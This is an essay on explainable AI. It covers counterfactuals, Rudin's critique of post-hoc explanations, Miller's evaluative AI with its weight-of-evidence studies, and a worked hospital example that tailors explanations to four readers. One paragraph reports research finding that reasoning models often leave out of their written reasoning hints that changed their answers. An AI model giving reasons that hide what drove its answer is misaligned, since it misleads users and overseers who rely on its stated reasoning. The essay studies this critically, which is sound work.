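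The search can also produce impossible people. In one early result, a student's race was changed to 0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black, and the researchers had to restrict race to 0 or 1. Images are harder to restrict because the smallest change that alters an image's label is often one that people can barely see. A radiologist might receive a "healthy" version of a scan that looks identical to her. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them.

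### Whether the explanation matches the model

A heat map may correctly show which part of an image a network is using without explaining the network's answer. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other marks the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is. A hospital could check for this problem by asking for the map for "abscess" as well as the one for "tumour". If the two look alike, the radiologist should treat the map only as a pointer to a region.

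Rudin also argues that no after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model can be completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, and people could use it instead. This is a good argument against explanations that are themselves models, such as LIME's linear equations, which have to be wrong somewhere. It is weaker against narrower claims. "With a debt of 2, you would have scored 4" is exactly true of the bank's model, even though it is too incomplete to replace the model.

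More worryingly, Rudin argues that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong grounds for them. A program might predict who will be arrested again from age and criminal history alone. Both are correlated with race in the American data she has worked with, so a second model that uses race could give nearly the same predictions. If the second model were used to explain the first, a defendant might be told that the program predicts his arrest because he is Black, when it has no information about his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Even if she is right, COMPAS may still be unfair, because a program can put Black defendants at a disadvantage through their age and criminal history.

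She wants people to use models they can follow from the start for any high-stakes decision. In her main example, three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A defendant could check his age and criminal record much more easily than all 130 entries.

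The bank's formula is also a model of this kind. An applicant who sees it learns the threshold and the weights, which the counterfactual left out, and can ask the bank to justify them, but she still has to check her own debt figure.

Rudin's case for readable models is strongest for data in meaningful categories, such as income or age, where she finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. She accepts that deep neural networks have large advantages for images, but thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. Gilpin and colleagues agree that a readable model is preferable if all else is equal, but doubt that one is always feasible, for example in a self-driving car that has to react immediately. Money is another obstacle, because a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to sell three rules that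 anyone can copy.

The fluent reasons that language models write can be unfaithful too. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

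A hospital could run a similar test on the model it plans to use by adding a line to a patient's notes saying that a senior colleague suspects a tumour, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, and the written reasons mention only the mass and the swelling, they have left out something that affected the diagnosis. The radiologist can still check whether the mass and the swelling are on the scan, but she should treat the reasons as claims about the patient, not as a record of how the model reached its answer.

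### Evidence for and against several answers

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. A radiologist may accept that a mass has an irregular edge and still ask why the software suggests a tumour and not an abscess. An answer to her question is a contrastive explanation. Miller had earlier recommended such explanations, but in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) he objects that they are a form of persuasion. The software picks one answer and shows the radiologist only what supports it and what counts against the alternatives. If she suspects an abscess, she gets no help making the case for one.

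Miller compares two imaginary friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, and all but three chose Prudence. This doesn't show that Prudence would help them make better decisions.

Miller proposes that software should behave like Prudence when the stakes are fairly high and the person has time to explore. In his example, a program for diagnosing skin lesions highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, and the doctor chooses which to open. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she might see that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back count in favour, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against. She then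 makes the diagnosis herself. Miller hopes this will prevent people from fixing on one answer, and cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early hypothesis and looked for evidence against it did best. But the software still selects which three diagnoses to highlight, so a doctor could easily overlook a fourth.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a calculation. They measure how strongly a feature supports an answer by its weight of evidence:

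> weight of evidence = log (how common the feature is if the answer is right ÷ how common it is if the answer is wrong)

A positive number supports the answer and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60 per cent of tumours and 20 per cent of other suspicious patches have an irregular edge, so the ratio is 3. Swelling occurs with 50 per cent of tumours and 25 per cent of the other patches, so its ratio is 2. If the two signs are independent, the logarithms of these ratios add, so finding both signs multiplies the odds of a tumour by 6.

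The reader also needs the starting odds. If one suspicious patch in ten is a tumour, the evidence raises the odds of a tumour from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40 per cent. The patch is probably something else, even though every piece of evidence on the screen favours a tumour. And if irregular tumours are more likely than others to swell, multiplying the two ratios counts some of the evidence twice. The model in the experiment assumed that features were independent.

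Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. A model also predicted the prices and was wrong about six of the houses. Some participants saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, some saw only that evidence, and the rest saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

| What people saw | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Chose a different answer when it was right |
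|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Its evidence only | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices also matched their confidence to their accuracy better than the other groups, and took no longer. But whether hiding the model's prediction helps depends on how often the model is wrong. If these percentages stayed the same and the model were wrong about fewer than roughly 24 per cent of houses, hiding its prediction would cause more wrong answers than it prevented. The real break-even point is probably higher, since someone who rejects a wrong price can still choose another wrong one.

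The evidence itself could also mislead people. For one house, everything on the screen favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. In a smaller follow-up study, every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested whether people make better decisions when they can choose to see evidence for and against a conclusion, and found no significant improvement. Participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each person. They could earn up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. One group worked without AI, and three others saw a recommendation, evidence, or both, respectively. The fifth group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income. Participants engaged only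 superficially with the evidence.

Several differences might explain the conflicting results. Kornowicz's participants had 20 facts to consider instead of six, and those in the fifth group had to ask for the evidence. They also judged only four cases, so they had less chance to get used to the display. Miller had already acknowledged that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Neither experiment involved experts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that displays positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses, but it only demonstrates the tool and doesn't show whether doctors diagnose better with it.

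Miller's proposal therefore seems worth testing with a neurosurgeon who has days to choose between a biopsy and another scan, but it does not suit an officer who has thirty seconds per building.

### Judging an explanation by what readers can do

An explanation should be easier to test if its designer has specified what the reader should be able to do afterwards. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose six groups of abilities. For the bank's loan software, they might look like this:

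| Ability | What the reader can do |
|---|---|
| Recognise | Read a score of 1 as a refusal |
| Assess | Notice that a refusal rests on a bad reason or a wrong figure |
| Predict | Estimate the score of an application she has not seen |
| Intervene | Change an application, or the model, to get a particular result |
| Explain | Describe in her own words what led to a refusal |
| Design | Specify a working system that meets the bank's requirements |

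The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but few readers need all six. Speith and colleagues use a hiring example like Herbert's, in which the applicant is also called April. To find out whether the company treated her unfairly, April has to assess what led to her rejection. An outside auditor has to assess the system's results as a whole and predict whether it will remain fair. The developer has to intervene if the system is unfair.

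A person can predict a system's decisions without recognizing which ones are wrong. For example, a loan officer may correctly predict that the software will refuse every self-employed applicant without noticing a problem. A researcher who tested only prediction would conclude that the explanation had worked, even though the officer would not catch any unfair refusals.

Speith and colleagues reject questionnaires that ask people whether they understood, because people can feel that they understand without having the relevant ability. They cite research in which people systematically overestimated how well they could explain everyday objects. People can also pass a test of ability by repeating a memorised explanation or guessing luckily, so the test should use new cases. For example, an applicant who has read that a debt of 2 would get her the loan could try to work out whether a debt of 2.5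 and an income of 5.75 would be enough. (It would, since 11.5 − 7.5 = 4.) She can answer if the bank has given her the formula, but probably not if it has given her only the counterfactual.

### One tumour finding, four explanations

Suppose the tumour software flags the left temporal lobe of the woman with persistent headaches. Her file lists no brain surgery, but the hospital has no records of treatment abroad. Four people need different explanations of this finding.

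| Reader | What she can do | Error she has to catch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Report a tumour, overrule the flag or ask for another scan | A scar that looks like a tumour | Two minutes, plus a phone call |
| Patient | Correct her history, ask questions, accept or refuse a biopsy | A missing fact in her file | A few days |
| Developer | Change or withdraw the model | An irrelevant clue in the image | Weeks |
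| Hospital's auditor | Recommend limits on the software's use | A group of patients it fails, or a check that does not work | Months |

The radiologist's version, with invented details like the others, could appear beside the scan:

> The marked region may contain a tumour. In our tests, 80 of 100 flagged patients without earlier brain surgery had a tumour, but only 6 of 20 with earlier surgery did. Scars caused most false alarms in patients with earlier surgery. This patient's file lists no surgery, but nobody has confirmed this since May 2024, and the file does not cover treatment abroad. Someone should ask her about earlier brain surgery. The rest of the scan still needs the usual reading, because the software missed 16 of 102 tumours in our tests.

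The explanation does not include reasons such as an irregular edge, because the radiologist can see the edge herself and the software cannot reliably report what it responded to.

The patient would get a letter after the radiologist has read the scan, and a conversation with her doctor:

> Your scan shows an area on the left side of your brain that may be a tumour. A computer program marked it, and a radiologist has looked at it and agrees that we need to find out what it is. Most people in your situation whose scans the program marked did have a tumour, but about 20 in 100 did not. These numbers are different if you have ever had an operation on your brain, here or abroad, because a scar can look like a tumour. Please tell us if you have. We suggest a biopsy, which means taking a small sample of the tissue to test. Your doctor will explain the risks. You can say no, or ask for a second opinion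 first.

A patient who has had surgery ought to become less confident in the finding, so this letter should not aim to build confidence, which Gilpin and colleagues include among the purposes of explanations for patients. The figure of 20 in 100 describes the program's flags before a radiologist has looked at them. If the hospital knows how often a flag is wrong after a radiologist has agreed with it, the letter should give the patient that figure instead.

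The developer needs to know how the score responds to changes in the image:

> Model 2.4 gave scan 1187 a score of 0.91 and flagged it because the score was above 0.50. Replacing the marked region with healthy tissue lowers the score to 0.18, covering the hospital's name lowers it to 0.90, and adjusting the brightness to match the older scanner lowers it to 0.64. Of the ten closest training scans, seven show tumours and three show scars. The biopsy result is not yet available.

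The hospital's name barely affected this score, but the scan's brightness affected it a lot. One scan is not enough to tell whether this is a fault, so the developer should repeat the comparison on several hundred scans with known diagnoses.

For auditors, Gilpin and colleagues recommend explanations that cover overall performance and the trail of human as well as algorithmic decisions. The auditor's version therefore puts the scan in the context of all the others:

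> Scan 1187 was one of 212 that the software flagged this quarter. The radiologist spent 50 seconds on it and agreed with the flag. Radiologists agreed with 203 of the 212 flags, and with 7 of 12 false alarms that the hospital had planted separately. In 61 of the 212 cases, including this one, nobody recorded asking the patient about earlier surgery.

The auditor could not have learned from the scan alone that radiologists were missing more than half of the planted errors, or that staff often skipped the question about surgery.

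Each version of the explanation needs its own test. The hospital could give radiologists flagged scans of old scars, with the surgery missing from the file, and count how many ask about past surgery. It could give volunteers the patient's letter and an invented medical history that includes an operation abroad, and see whether they mention the operation. The developer's colleagues could train a model to rely on the hospital's name and see whether the developer notices. The auditor could receive records in which the software does badly for patients over 75, to test whether the auditor finds the problem.

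Suppose the patient reads her letter and phones to say she had a brain operation in Spain in 2019. The radiologist should look at the scan again with the figure of 6 in 20 in mind, and the doctor has to tell the patient that a tumour is less likely than the letter suggested. The hospital also has to correct her file, or the next doctor to open it will start from the same mistake.
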